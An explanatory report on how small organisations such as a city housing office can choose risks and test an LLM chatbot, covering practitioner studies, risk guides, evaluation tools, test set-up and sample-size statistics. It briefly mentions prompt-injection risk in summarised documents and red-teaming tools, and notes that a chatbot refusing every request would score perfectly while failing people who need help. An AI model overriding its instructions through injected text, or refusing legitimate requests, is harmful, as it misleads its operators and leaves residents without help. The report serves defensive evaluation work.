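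A research scientist at a start-up said that large benchmarks did not fit well with ordinary software development. The company preferred a small, carefully chosen set of tests that a system must pass before release, and it was unclear how to get from a large benchmark to "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". An average score over thousands of questions can stay the same while the product starts to fail on the few that matter most. A list of 30 cases is also short enough for one part-time officer to read, understand and keep up to date.

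Participants said little about reliability, which means getting similar results each time an instrument is used in a similar way. Research has shown that many instruments are unreliable, but most participants had rejected an instrument for other reasons before considering its reliability. This gap is worrying when the system being evaluated is as inconsistent as New York's chatbot.

Eastmere might have an easier time than these participants in one respect. Stereotyping is an abstract idea that people define differently. Participants reported similar trouble with other contested ideas, such as disinformation, but not with things anyone can observe directly, such as whether a system produces a phone number. An income limit for housing benefit is closer to the second kind, so two honest testers should agree on the answers, although somebody still has to write the questions.

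A fourteenth or fifteenth interview might have changed the findings, though the researchers stopped only when new interviews revealed no new kinds of difficulty. A bigger concern is that the researchers think people who had struggled with public instruments were more likely to take part. They emailed 73 practitioners cold and got one interview. The study can therefore be used to identify difficulties, but not to estimate how common they are.

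Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, asked why practitioners discount public benchmarks. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy and had used benchmarks or decided against them. People in all three fields used scores to compare models. Academics generally thought this was good enough for tracking progress in research, but people in product and policy often did not think it was enough for choosing a model to use.

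A low score could stop a team from using a model, but a high one did not ensure that the team would go ahead. Participants commonly complained that the test differed too much from the job. Some built their own evaluations, which were closer to the job but still often not good enough to settle a decision. Hardy and colleagues also describe earlier research on five AI tools at a US hospital, none of which performed as well as its measured accuracy against experts' labels had suggested.

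Van der Maden's interviewees took a similar view of public benchmarks. A large company that rejects a public benchmark can write its own test, as many of Harvey's participants did, but a charity may have no alternative.

### Small teams and public agencies

Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, at a time when few researchers had looked outside the large technology companies. Twelve of the interviewees worked at start-ups. Seven belonged to organisations in the lowest of four resource bands, and most of those organisations had fewer than 15 employees. One of the seven worked in a city's analytics office, where the models were typically quick prototypes.

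Money limited how carefully these teams could test. When a developer trains the same model several times on the same data, each version has slightly different flaws, so large companies train several and keep the best. Only one interviewee's company did this, and it was the one most like a large technology firm. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs knew about the problem but could not afford the extra training.

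Expectations also caused strain. Two start-ups that taught languages found users expected translations at least as good as Google's. Neither could afford to use Google's service or to match it, so both offered a more limited product. An interviewee in real estate thought Amazon's ready-made models were good products but wanted to be able to inspect and debug them. Several others struggled to explain the limits of machine learning to managers, and one consultant turned down clients who understood too little.

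Hopkins and Booth also noticed that individuals at small organisations generally had fewer resources and less developed ways of checking for bias than their counterparts at large companies, but more power to make decisions. The founder of a five-person firm, for example, can switch off a chatbot without asking anyone.

Some organisations did not recognise that the subject concerned them. Interviewees often said "we don't do ML" even when their company advertised it, and several companies declined to take part for that reason. An organisation that doesn't think it uses machine learning is unlikely to look for a tool to test it. Firms could easily make the same mistake with bookkeeping and billing programs that have built-in AI, like those small firms described to the Federal Reserve.

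These interviews are more than five years old, and the participants mostly built their own models. A deployer that rents a foundation model avoids the expense of training it, but more organisations probably want to inspect someone else's model now than did then.

Public agencies have had even less attention. Holstein and colleagues describe earlier interviews by Veale and colleagues with public-sector practitioners in areas such as predictive policing and the detection of child mistreatment. These practitioners often had experience thinking about fairness but were fairly new to machine learning, while Holstein's interviewees tended to be the other way round. A toolkit that suits one group may therefore not suit the other. For example, a housing officer might already understand why age matters in benefit decisions but need a lot of help with the software.

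The newer interviews don't fill this gap. Some of van der Maden's interviewees worked in small organisations, and four of Harvey's were from start-ups or a non-profit, but they all built or evaluated AI as part of their jobs. None of these studies involved watching a part-time IT officer or a clinic manager open an evaluation tool for the first time.

### Poor tools, or too little time and authority

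Researchers disagree about the common cause of these difficulties. One explanation is that the tools are poor, so better metrics, documentation and interfaces would lead more people to use them. The other is that organisations don't give people the time to test or the authority to act on what they find, and improving the software would not change that.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit (2022)* supports the second view. Its analysis of 27 AI ethics toolkits found that most treat ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even when they urge those staff to involve many other people. The toolkits give little help with the politics of involving others, such as what an employee should do if a manager does not want to hear about a problem. The study examined documents, so it is evidence of what the designers imagined rather than what users experienced.

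Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 people in the software industry and reached a different conclusion. They used a standard theory of technology adoption, which relates several attitudes to how strongly people intend to use a tool and how often they report using it. The numbers below are path coefficients. Each is the estimated rise in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

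| Factor | Effect on intention | Effect on reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the toolkit to be useful | 0.465 | Not tested directly |
| Habit | 0.323 | 0.543 |
| Intending to use it | – | 0.161 |
| Support and resources at work | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.091 (not significant) |
| Expecting it to be easy | 0.056 (not significant) | Not tested directly |
| Other people's opinions | 0.011 (not significant) | Not tested directly |
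| Enjoyment | −0.067 (not significant) | Not tested directly |

Voria and colleagues infer that practitioners decide largely for themselves whether to use the toolkit, based on whether it works, and don't regard support from their organisation as critical. If so, both explanations need revising, because ease of use had no significant effect either.

However, the sample makes it risky to draw the same conclusions for Eastmere. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave priority to those who already knew fairness toolkits well from work. The survey therefore probably missed people who gave up on the first day because the software was too hard, or whose employers never let them try it. The effect of habit is also nearly circular, since people who use a tool automatically will report using it often. The estimate for workplace support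 was small but positive, with a p-value of 0.091, so a larger survey might have found an effect. A single survey also can't establish causation.

The expected usefulness of a tool is harder to dismiss as a condition for adoption. Hardy and colleagues applied the same family of theories to benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks met most of the conditions but fell short on usefulness. Harvey's participants likewise first checked whether an instrument measured what they needed.

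The design of each of the other studies limited what it could find. Deng and Richardson supplied the toolkit and set aside the time, so they could expose faults in the software but could not find out whether an employer would have allowed those hours. Holstein, and Hopkins and Booth, asked about whole jobs, so they heard more about budgets and priorities and less about particular buttons and error messages. Harvey and colleagues asked about both, but they built their interviews around seven qualities of a good instrument, such as validity, and left workplace barriers to open questions, which made complaints about tools more likely to come up.

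One of Holstein's findings comes close to a direct comparison. Interviewees described their teams as proactive in looking for security risks but reactive about fairness. The same teams could evidently test before release when their organisation expected it. But security teams also had more mature tools and clearer definitions of failure, so this doesn't separate the two explanations. None of these studies ran an experiment that could, such as giving some organisations a better tool and others a few paid days for testing, then counting how many were still testing six months later.

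On present evidence, the two causes probably make each other worse. When a benchmark doesn't fit the product, a large company can spend some weeks building a replacement, but a small charity gives up. For most under-resourced deployers, the most valuable improvement to a tool is probably one that saves time, because it helps whichever explanation is right. Deployers also need the authority to act on the results, which no evaluation suite can give them. The founder of a small firm usually has it, but Eastmere's officer would need the head of housing to agree before taking the chatbot offline.

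## Choosing what to test without a safety specialist

A tool can save a small team time by helping it choose what to test. "Safety" covers everything from insults to stolen data, and a housing office that tries to test for all of it will probably test nothing well. Companies with more resources want help with this too. More than 30 companies took part in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tested AI products in real use. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), one of the four areas participants suggested for future work was industry standards on "what to test".

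### Singapore's five risks

IMDA drew on that pilot for its Starter Kit, a voluntary guide that reached version 1.0 in January 2026. The guide focuses on the five risks IMDA considers most common in businesses' LLM applications. The table also shows which public benchmarks IMDA suggests for each risk.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Suggested public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The application invents facts or misstates its sources | Singapore's law and general facts about the region, all still in development in January 2026 |
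| Bias in decision making | Its recommendations or decisions are systematically unfair to some groups | None, because fairness depends on the use |
| Undesirable content | It produces hateful, illegal or policy-breaking text | One available in Moonshot, others in development |
| Data leakage | It reveals sensitive information | None, because each application holds different data |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | An attacker overrides its safety rules | Several, mainly as a source of attack techniques |

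Ready-made tests are easiest to find for hateful text and common attacks, which look much the same everywhere. A deployer that cares most about its own rules or data has to write the test questions itself.

IMDA recommends three steps for choosing among the five risks, and illustrates them with a hospital's internal chatbot. The deployer first lists the common ways people will use the application. Hospital staff might ask the chatbot to summarise a patient's history or to advise how urgently someone needs care. The deployer then checks which risks apply to each use. A summary could omit a condition or invent one, while advice on urgency could be wrong or could systematically recommend less care for some groups. Finally, the deployer decides which risks are serious enough to matter, usually because a bad answer could damage its reputation or break the law. Harm to people's safety or life opportunities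 also counts.

IMDA suggests that leaks and attacks may matter less for this chatbot because only staff use it. It is reasonable to rank these risks lower for that reason, but skipping the tests would be risky because not every employee should see every patient's history, and a document the chatbot summarises could contain hidden instructions. IMDA recommends a small test even for risks that seem minor.

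This method starts from what matters to the deployer and the people affected. A team could instead start from a comprehensive risk framework and remove the risks that don't apply, which takes longer but gives more reassurance when the stakes are high. A team that uses the quicker method should write down the reasons for its choices, because it may have to justify them later.

The guide also advises teams that can't afford full testing. They can run a suitable part of a benchmark and spend more only if the results are poor. Repeating a test makes the result more trustworthy, but a team can run the whole set once and repeat only the questions with borderline answers. This could miss a question that happened to go well the first time, as New York's voucher question once did for a reporter.

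### A start-up's short list

IMDA's example of a small team is CREX, a start-up whose platform uses hotels' invoices, purchase records and electricity bills to estimate their carbon emissions. Other AI systems, such as those that rank hotels for travellers, can then read the results. CREX had never looked for risks systematically before it used the three steps. It decided that the main risk was inaccurate emissions figures, followed by users trying to make the system report zero emissions, and leaks of one customer's data to another.

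According to IMDA's *Team CREX*, the start-up then tied the model's answers to a database of verified emissions factors, added human checks, and compared outputs with known correct results. It had not yet started formally tracking hallucinations, the risk it had ranked first. The case study reports large improvements, including features that took 18 hours to develop instead of 18 months, but doesn't show how much the safety work contributed. It is good evidence that a start-up can produce a sensible short list, but not that the list led to better results.

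CREX also had guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte as part of an incubator run by Meta, which makes the Llama models. After a workshop for more than 100 organisations, the incubator gave 40 of them six months of business and technical mentoring, according to EDB's *Meta boosts AI innovation in Singapore with Llama Demo Day*. A charity that downloads the guide gets none of this support.

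### Eastmere's short list

Eastmere's IT officer has no mentor either, but could go through the steps with someone from the housing office who knows the rules. Residents' usual questions are easy to list, and the chatbot could answer any of them incorrectly.

For a finer ranking, IMDA lists four factors that affect how severe a failure would be and six that affect how likely it is. The officer and the colleague might fill them in like this.

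| Factor | Affects | Eastmere's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes subject | Severity | Yes, a wrong answer can cost a family its rent money |
| Who bears the harm | Severity | Residents on low incomes, some of them elderly or disabled |
| Internal or public use | Severity | Public |
| Connected systems | Severity | Only the search over the city's web pages |
| Human oversight | Likelihood | Nobody checks a reply before the resident reads it |
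| Volume of output | Likelihood | Too much for one part-time officer to read |
| Testing of the underlying model | Likelihood | The maker tested it, but not on Eastmere's rules |
| Fine-tuning | Likelihood | None |
| Open-ended input | Likelihood | Residents can type anything |
| Complexity | Likelihood | High when a household's income or members change |

Inaccuracy is the first thing to test for. The officer should spend most of the time on questions about eligibility, paperwork and changes of income, plus a few that the chatbot ought to decline, such as questions about another city's rules.

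Undesirable content ranks low overall, except for emergencies such as suicide and abuse, which IMDA treats as especially severe. Someone about to lose their home may mention either, so the officer should check that the chatbot then tells them where to get help.

Bias is harder to rank because the chatbot doesn't decide applications, but its advice can affect who applies. The two colleagues could ask the same question as a resident of 30 and as a resident of 70, and check that the answers differ only where the rules do. Attacks could embarrass the city, but an attacker would find no personal records and couldn't change anyone's benefit. Leaks matter little while the chatbot draws only on public web pages. A few questions on each of these three risks would be enough to start.

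The housing officer's involvement is essential, because an IT officer working alone might rank attacks first simply from knowing them from other software. The reputational and legal tests could mislead both officers, since a family that wrongly believes it doesn't qualify may never discover the mistake, let alone complain or sue. The effect on life opportunities is the better guide in this case.

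### The UK's questionnaire

To simplify how organisations manage AI, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft self-assessment, *AI Management Essentials* (2024). It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, but mainly for small firms and start-ups. DSIT condensed three long documents: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI; a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute; and the EU's AI Act.

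DSIT's draft was a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten sections, grouped under internal processes, managing risks, and communication. Its questions included whether the organisation kept a record of its AI systems, whether it assessed their risks, and who dealt with complaints. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but the draft contained only the questions.

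The questionnaire assessed management processes and did not test any AI system. Eastmere could truthfully report that it had an AI policy, a risk assessment and a complaints form while its chatbot gave every resident the wrong income limit. Some of the questions would still have been useful, such as whether the organisation had defined conditions under which it would stop using a system. The audit of New York's chatbot contains no sign that the city had done this.

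Users could skip questions that did not apply to them, but one skip rule worked badly for buyers of AI. Buyers first had to say whether they had records of "the full extent of the data" used to train a system they had bought, and few customers of a foundation model could say yes. Anyone who answered "not for any" skipped the next question, on whether they had checked that data for bias. But a small buyer could do such a check without seeing any training data, because DSIT's explanation of these checks included asking the supplier for the results of its bias audits.

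The consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew 65 responses. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) summarises them mostly without numbers, using phrases such as "some respondents". The vast majority considered the tool valuable. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, called it "clear and easy to understand" in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*. Others objected to technical terms and to subjective questions that people without expertise would struggle to answer. Respondents also pointed out that buyers often can't see a supplier's training data or internal processes. Opinions were mixed on whether the tool asked too much of small firms.

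DSIT had proposed turning the form into an interactive decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. An overwhelming majority of respondents thought this would be easy to use, and respondents expected it to help small firms especially. However, they were judging a plan, because the draft was a document to print or mark up on screen. A decision tree also can't fix a badly chosen question, and this one would have led buyers past the question on supplier checks more smoothly.

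Many respondents wanted separate routes for organisations of different sizes and roles. In February 2026 DSIT acknowledged that the scope had been too broad and announced that it would not publish the tool. It instead plans guidance on basic governance for small firms that deploy AI. Another UK resource, *AI Governance for Business* (2026) from the AI adoption programme BridgeAI, already starts from particular uses. Using its AI Use Case Framework, an organisation writes a structured profile of each use of AI, then identifies the risks and ways to reduce them.

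A small team with one chatbot will start testing sooner if it begins with the chatbot, as in Singapore, rather than with the organisation. An agency that doesn't know how many AI systems it has needs to list them first, and the opening section of the UK questionnaire would have prompted it to do so.

### Software that suggests harms

The guide and the questionnaire both leave the thinking to people, but researchers have tried to automate part of it. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) thought the best time to consider harm was while someone was still writing an application's instructions, so they built *Farsight*, a free add-on for the programs people use to write them.

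Farsight compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures. A warning symbol becomes more prominent when many of the reports resemble the instructions. Clicking it opens a sidebar with the closest reports, along with uses and harms suggested by an LLM. The user can then open a tree diagram and ask the LLM for possible uses, the people each use affects, and the harms those people might suffer. The user can edit or delete anything. Farsight outputs the harms as a text file.

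The reminder seems necessary. Before building the final version, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing them.

The main study had 42 participants, also from Google. Each listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help, used one of three aids on a different application, and then listed the harms of an article summariser without help. Fourteen people used each aid. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average the second time. Those who had used a simpler version without the tree listed 3.0 more, and those who had used a document of existing guidance listed 0.1 fewer. The warning and sidebar may therefore be enough for a team with little time.

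Seven raters judged the new harms no more likely and no more severe than the earlier ones, but the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study therefore can't establish whether the extra harms were worth a tester's time.

Some of Farsight's suggestions were far-fetched, such as scammers using a maths tutor to explain investment schemes. It also offered no remedies, which left some participants anxious. One said, "I feel like I can't do much about it." Everyone in the study worked for a large technology company, so it is unclear how a housing officer would react, but a long list of frightening possibilities could easily put off someone with one free afternoon.

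### Software that writes the test

Aymara AI, a tool from an American start-up, also writes the test questions. The user supplies a description of the system and a plain-language policy, such as a rule against giving legal advice without a disclaimer. An AI model then writes questions meant to get the system to break the policy. The user runs the questions through the system and sends back the answers, and an LLM judge marks each one safe or unsafe, with an explanation. The score is the share of safe answers.

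In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tried this with ten policies and 25 questions per policy. Contreras works for the start-up, so this is the vendor's own evaluation. The 20 models, tested in May and June 2025, had average scores ranging from 52.4% to 86.2%. They scored 95.7% on misinformation but only 53.8% on unqualified professional advice.

Contreras dropped 24 of the 250 questions after an automatic check found that the judge had marked answers to them inconsistently. Five of the 24 were among the 25 questions on professional advice, probably the policy closest to Eastmere's work. A person who could not see the judge's verdicts then marked 226 of the remaining answers and agreed with the judge on 93% of them. When the judge called an answer unsafe, it was wrong 11% of the time, and it missed 9% of the answers that the person considered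 unsafe. Because Contreras had already removed the most ambiguous questions, a deployer who doesn't do the same should expect more mistakes.

The questions also depend on what the policy contains. For misinformation, the generator's examples were about vaccines and the flat Earth. Nobody had told the generator Eastmere's income limit, so a model could handle every example perfectly and still get the limit wrong. Even with broad policies, Contreras had to supply handwritten examples for three of the ten.

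Another problem is that the judge counted refusals as safe, so a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%. Counting refusals as safe makes sense for requests to commit fraud, but a housing office's chatbot fails when it refuses to answer a family that needs help. A deployer has to test for that separately.

### Risk cards with evidence

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that adds published evidence to the suggestions. The system is unrelated to Singapore's testing service of the same name.

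The user gives LITMUS a description of the planned use and a catalogue of possible risks, in this case MIT's, which has 24 categories. For each category, LITMUS forms a claim, for example that unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice control. It splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the system, searches the web for relevant texts, and classifies each text as supporting or contradicting the claim. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, LITMUS adds the risk to a "risk card" with links to the sources.

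The researchers tested LITMUS on 200 cases based on real incidents, where the risk should appear, and 120 cases written by ChatGPT, where it shouldn't. LITMUS found the risk in 196 of the 200 but also raised 33 false alarms among the 120. Its F1 score, which balances missed risks against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91. An ordinary language model asked the same questions scored 0.92, so LITMUS's search did not improve accuracy, but it did provide real sources. The researchers checked 75 of the ordinary model's citations and found that fewer than one in five were entirely correct.

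The wording of the claim also affected LITMUS's errors. When the researchers stated that something was *not* a risk, false alarms fell from 33 to 11, but missed real risks rose from 4 to 23. A deployer would generally prefer more false alarms, since it is easier to cross out an irrelevant risk than to notice a missing one.

Crossing out the irrelevant risks takes time, though. Suppose six of the 24 categories apply to Eastmere's chatbot. With the error rates from the first wording, the card would list about six relevant risks and five irrelevant ones. Someone would have to read the evidence for all eleven, and even experts may disagree about it. When three experts reviewed 50 of the system's judgements, each pair agreed on average only 67% of the time about whether a text was relevant to the risk.

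Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that LITMUS tends to miss risks that nobody has written about. It can also draw the wrong conclusion from a well-studied subject. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after its price predictions proved inaccurate. Given an anonymized description of that use, LITMUS found research on accurate price predictions and classified poor performance as not a relevant risk. Similarly, articles about successful council chatbots would be no evidence that Eastmere's chatbot works.

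None of these three studies followed a deployer from the suggestions to a finished test. For now, a small team could list the risks itself, then use such software to look for any it missed. If the team starts with the software's list, it may spend hours deleting suggestions it doesn't need.

### What a short list leaves out

Even a careful list of risks reflects its writers' choices. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* records that an earlier version of the Starter Kit had four risks and left out bias. That version would not have prompted a deployer to compare answers for younger and older residents.

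The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026) names three risks, one of which, weaknesses in the supply chain, is not among Singapore's five. Eastmere faces this risk because it depends on a model provider and on software that a departed contractor installed. Asking the chatbot about housing benefit would not reveal a security hole in that software.

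The five risks also concern only the text an application produces. If Eastmere let its chatbot submit benefit forms, the chatbot could do harm through wrong actions as well as wrong answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate framework, updated in May 2026, for such AI agents.

Some harms don't appear in the chatbot's answers. If the city closed its telephone line because the chatbot was doing well, residents without internet access would be worse off even if every answer were correct. Participants in the Farsight study disagreed about whether harms to people who don't use an application should count. A housing office can hardly ignore these harms, but it would find them by talking to residents rather than running an evaluation suite.

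A small team can't test for everything, but it can record what it left out and why. If Eastmere's officer writes "leaks: low priority, because the chatbot holds no personal records", whoever maintains the chatbot next will know to reconsider when the city adds a login.

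## Setting up a test and deciding how large it must be

Eastmere's officer has a short list of risks, with wrong answers about housing benefit at the top. The officer must next connect an evaluation suite to the chatbot and decide how many questions to ask, and a mistake in either step can give a bad chatbot a good score.

### Connecting the suite to the chatbot

The officer first needs access keys, which are long passwords that let one program use another. One key is for the chatbot, and if the test uses an LLM judge, the officer needs a second key, often from a different company. According to AI Verify Foundation, Moonshot's test for leaks of private data uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, while most of its tests for harmful content use a model hosted by Together AI. A city may need a purchase order and a data protection check for each new account.

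The next piece is an adapter, a settings file or short program that puts each question into the form the chatbot expects and extracts the answer from the reply. Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API* describes how to write one. The user enters the chatbot's web address, copies the format of an ordinary request, puts a placeholder where the question goes, and specifies which part of the reply holds the answer. If the user skips the last step, the adapter returns the whole reply. Suppose Eastmere's chatbot returns the web passages it found along with its answer. A program that looks for the correct income limit could find it in a passage and record a pass, even though the answer gave the wrong figure.

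Promptfoo's *Connecting to Targets* lists other common obstacles. A chatbot behind a log-in needs a valid token, a kind of temporary pass, with each request. Its host may block a program that sends many questions quickly unless somebody exempts the tester. Many chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, and Promptfoo suggests adding a separate address that returns each answer whole. Eastmere's contractor has left, so the officer may have to ask the hosting company for these changes and wait.

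A token can also expire halfway through a run. If the chatbot then answers every remaining question with a log-in page, a test for insults will find none in those replies and mark them all as passes.

Conversations need one more setting. A resident might ask about the income limit and then type "what if my son moves out?", which the chatbot can interpret only with the first message. Some applications store the conversation, while others expect the full transcript with every new message. Promptfoo's *Session Management* gives a setting for each. The wrong setting may send the chatbot the earlier messages twice or not at all. Unrelated questions should go in separate sessions, because an answer about students could otherwise influence the next reply.

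### Testing the bare model by mistake

The easiest connection to set up is often to the wrong system. Moonshot has ready-made connections to popular models, which need only a key, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Connecting to LLMs*. To test their own application, users have to create a new connection and choose its type from a list. If the right type is missing, someone has to add it by copying an existing Python file and editing the code. Neither the web form nor the command line can add a type, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Create connector*.

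AI Verify Foundation's beginner's guide, *Running your first test*, uses an OpenAI model as its example, so someone at Eastmere could follow it faithfully and grade OpenAI's model instead of the city's chatbot. Promptfoo's users could make the same mistake. One of Promptfoo's sample configurations labels plain GPT-5 "customer-service-agent", and a manager who saw that label on a report would reasonably assume that the team had tested the whole service.

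The officer can check for this in a few minutes by sending three questions through the suite:

- One should have an answer that appears only on Eastmere's website, such as the housing office's Thursday closing time.
- Another should be something the chatbot's instructions tell it to decline, such as a request for a poem.
- The third should be an ordinary question about benefits, which the officer also types into the public web page to compare the two answers.

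A bare model will probably fail the first question and write the poem. The third question can also reveal that a test copy of the chatbot still uses last year's documents.

### A web form, a command line or an automatic check

The table compares three ways to run a test, using the current documentation for Moonshot and Promptfoo.

| | Moonshot's web form | Promptfoo's command line | Promptfoo in continuous integration |
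|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Install Python 3.11 (no other version), Node.js and npm, then type three commands | Install Node.js and write a settings file | Write the settings file and a workflow file, and store the keys as secrets |
| Connecting a custom chatbot | Fill in a form, or write Python if the connection type is missing | Describe the request and reply in the settings file | Same as the command line |
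| Starting a run | Click through the form | Type one command | Happens when someone edits the prompts or the tests, or on a schedule |
| Result | A grade from A to E and a downloadable report | A pass or fail for each case | The same, and a poor result can block the change |

The form is pleasant to use once it is running. In AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks an application, enters the keys, picks a test, chooses the number of prompts and clicks "Run". But AI Verify Foundation's *Installing Moonshot for User Interface* shows that the user must first install Moonshot from a command line. The ready-made tests of factual accuracy are also a poor fit for Eastmere, since they cover general knowledge and facts about Singapore. A housing chatbot that correctly declined to answer questions about mathematics would score very badly.

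Continuous integration needs the most preparation. The sample workflow in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* starts a test when someone changes the files that hold the prompts or the tests. This suits a company that keeps its chatbot's instructions alongside its code. If Eastmere's officer edits the instructions on the hosting company's website, no file will change to trigger the workflow, although it could still run every night. Moonshot's users have to connect the tool to continuous integration themselves, and SGAISI's *Welcome to MoonshotAISI's Documentation* refers them to a technical reference for programmers.

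For a first test, Eastmere would probably do best with the command line. The settings file takes some effort, but it can hold the city's own questions, and the officer can later reuse it in an automatic check.

### A city that does this

Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, tests an assistant that answers data protection questions for its children and young people's department. ITK AI's *Session 3*, part of a training course for the city's AI team, goes through the real test file. One question is whether a school may text photographs to parents. The tests check whether the assistant answers correctly, finds the right document and passage, and refers questions outside its subject to the data protection team.

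The city's developers wrote their own adapter, which reads the keys from a separate file so that nobody has to paste them into a shared test. It also returns the answer and the retrieved documents separately, which avoids the false pass described earlier.

Even with a finished adapter, staff have to download several files, correct the file locations in the settings, rename the stored keys and set up Python before the example runs. The city's list of available models includes both assistants and the bare models they are built on. ITK AI explains that staff should normally test the assistants and use the bare models as judges, but someone in a hurry could easily pick the wrong one.

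Aarhus shows that a public body can test its own application with free software. But Aarhus has developers who maintain the adapter and a course to teach everyone else, and Eastmere has neither.

### Set-up time and coding agents

Connecting a tool to the application being tested has become easier, as software security tester Geoff Walton describes in *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026). In 2025, testers had to write adapters before they could use PyRIT or a similar framework on a client's application. By September 2026, they often only had to adjust the format of one request, and could ask an AI model to write the rest. Walton still did not find the work "exactly point-and-click". Keeping sessions open, getting tokens and noticing when they expired remained a nuisance for testers, and a badly formatted message could still lead them to test the wrong layer of the application.

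Toolmakers have also started to automate the work. Version 0.118.1 of promptfoo added an AI feature that fills in the connection form, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo*. *Promptfoo Provider Setup* gives coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) instructions for handling log-ins, formatting requests and extracting the answer. It recommends a small working trial over a clever design.

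This is evidence that the help exists, but not of how much time it saves. Walton is an expert describing personal experience and doesn't report any hours. A fair trial would give some deployers a coding agent and others only the manual, then measure how long each group took to get a correct result from the right system.

An agent will probably save Eastmere's officer most of the work on the adapter, but it can't approve a new supplier or persuade the hosting company to lift a limit on requests. It might also connect to the bare model because that works on the first try, so the officer should ask the three check questions no matter who wrote the adapter. A separate test key with a low spending limit would reduce the damage if the agent made a mistake.

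### How many questions to ask

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but acknowledges that there is no single correct number. A simple probability calculation shows what a test of this size can establish.

Suppose the chatbot fails on a fraction p of all the questions residents ask. One question drawn at random passes with probability 1 − p, so n questions drawn independently all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the officer wants to know how bad the chatbot could still be. The usual answer is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

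p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For more than about 30 questions it is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

By the same reasoning, if a fault affects 1% of questions, a test of n questions includes at least one affected question with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| Random questions, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of meeting a 1% fault |
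|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 95% |

(The exact solution for the last row is 298.07 questions, so 298 falls just short of 95%.)

Thirty clean passes are therefore weaker evidence than they look. If residents ask Eastmere's chatbot 1,000 questions a month, a failure rate of 9.5% would mean 95 bad answers a month. Thirty questions are still worth asking, because a chatbot that gets a fifth of its answers wrong would almost certainly fail at least one.

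Detecting very rare faults takes far more prompts. In a footnote, IMDA says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but the formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%. Either number is too many for a small team to run, so the team has to limit rare but serious harms in other ways, such as a guardrail that sends anyone who mentions suicide to a helpline.

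Most tests turn up some failures. The officer then wants a margin of error around the pass rate, which is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is now the pass rate. At 95%, the margin is about ±4.3 percentage points with 100 questions and ±1.1 points with 1,600. Sixteen times as many questions make the result only four times as precise. The formula is also a little rough this close to 100%. A more exact calculation for 95 passes out of 100 gives a range from 88.7% to 98.4%, so the chatbot could be further below the measured rate than above it.

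Comparing two versions of the chatbot takes more questions than testing one. If each version gets its own 100 random questions and scores around 95%, the margin on the difference is about ±6 points, so a rise from 93% to 96% could easily be luck. A better method is to ask both versions the same questions and look at the ones whose result changed.

### When the formulas don't apply

All of these numbers depend on drawing the test questions at random from those residents really ask. The officer could get close to this by exporting the chatbot's log, deleting names and other personal details, and using a spreadsheet to pick rows at random. Before launch there is no log, but old emails to the housing office are a fair substitute.

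A score on made-up questions can't be turned into a failure rate for residents, however many questions there are. The chatbot will probably do better on questions the officer copies from the website's list of common questions than it does with residents, and it will do worse on the nastiest cases a colleague can think of. The same applies to Litmus, Singapore's shared testing service, whose 1,600 prompts are meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies. An application that handles 95% of them safely might do much better with ordinary users.

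Hand-picked questions are still useful. The start-up scientist who wanted 30 cases that should never fail was asking for a list of known dangers, which can catch an old mistake if it returns. But passing all 30 hand-picked cases doesn't show that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

Similar questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose the officer writes ten questions and asks an AI model to reword each one ten ways, making 100 prompts. If the chatbot knows the student rules, it will probably answer all ten versions of the student question correctly. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 100 prompts give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin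 of error at a 95% pass rate grows from ±4.3 points to ±10. If all ten versions of a question always pass or fail together, the 100 prompts give only as much information as ten, and a run with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

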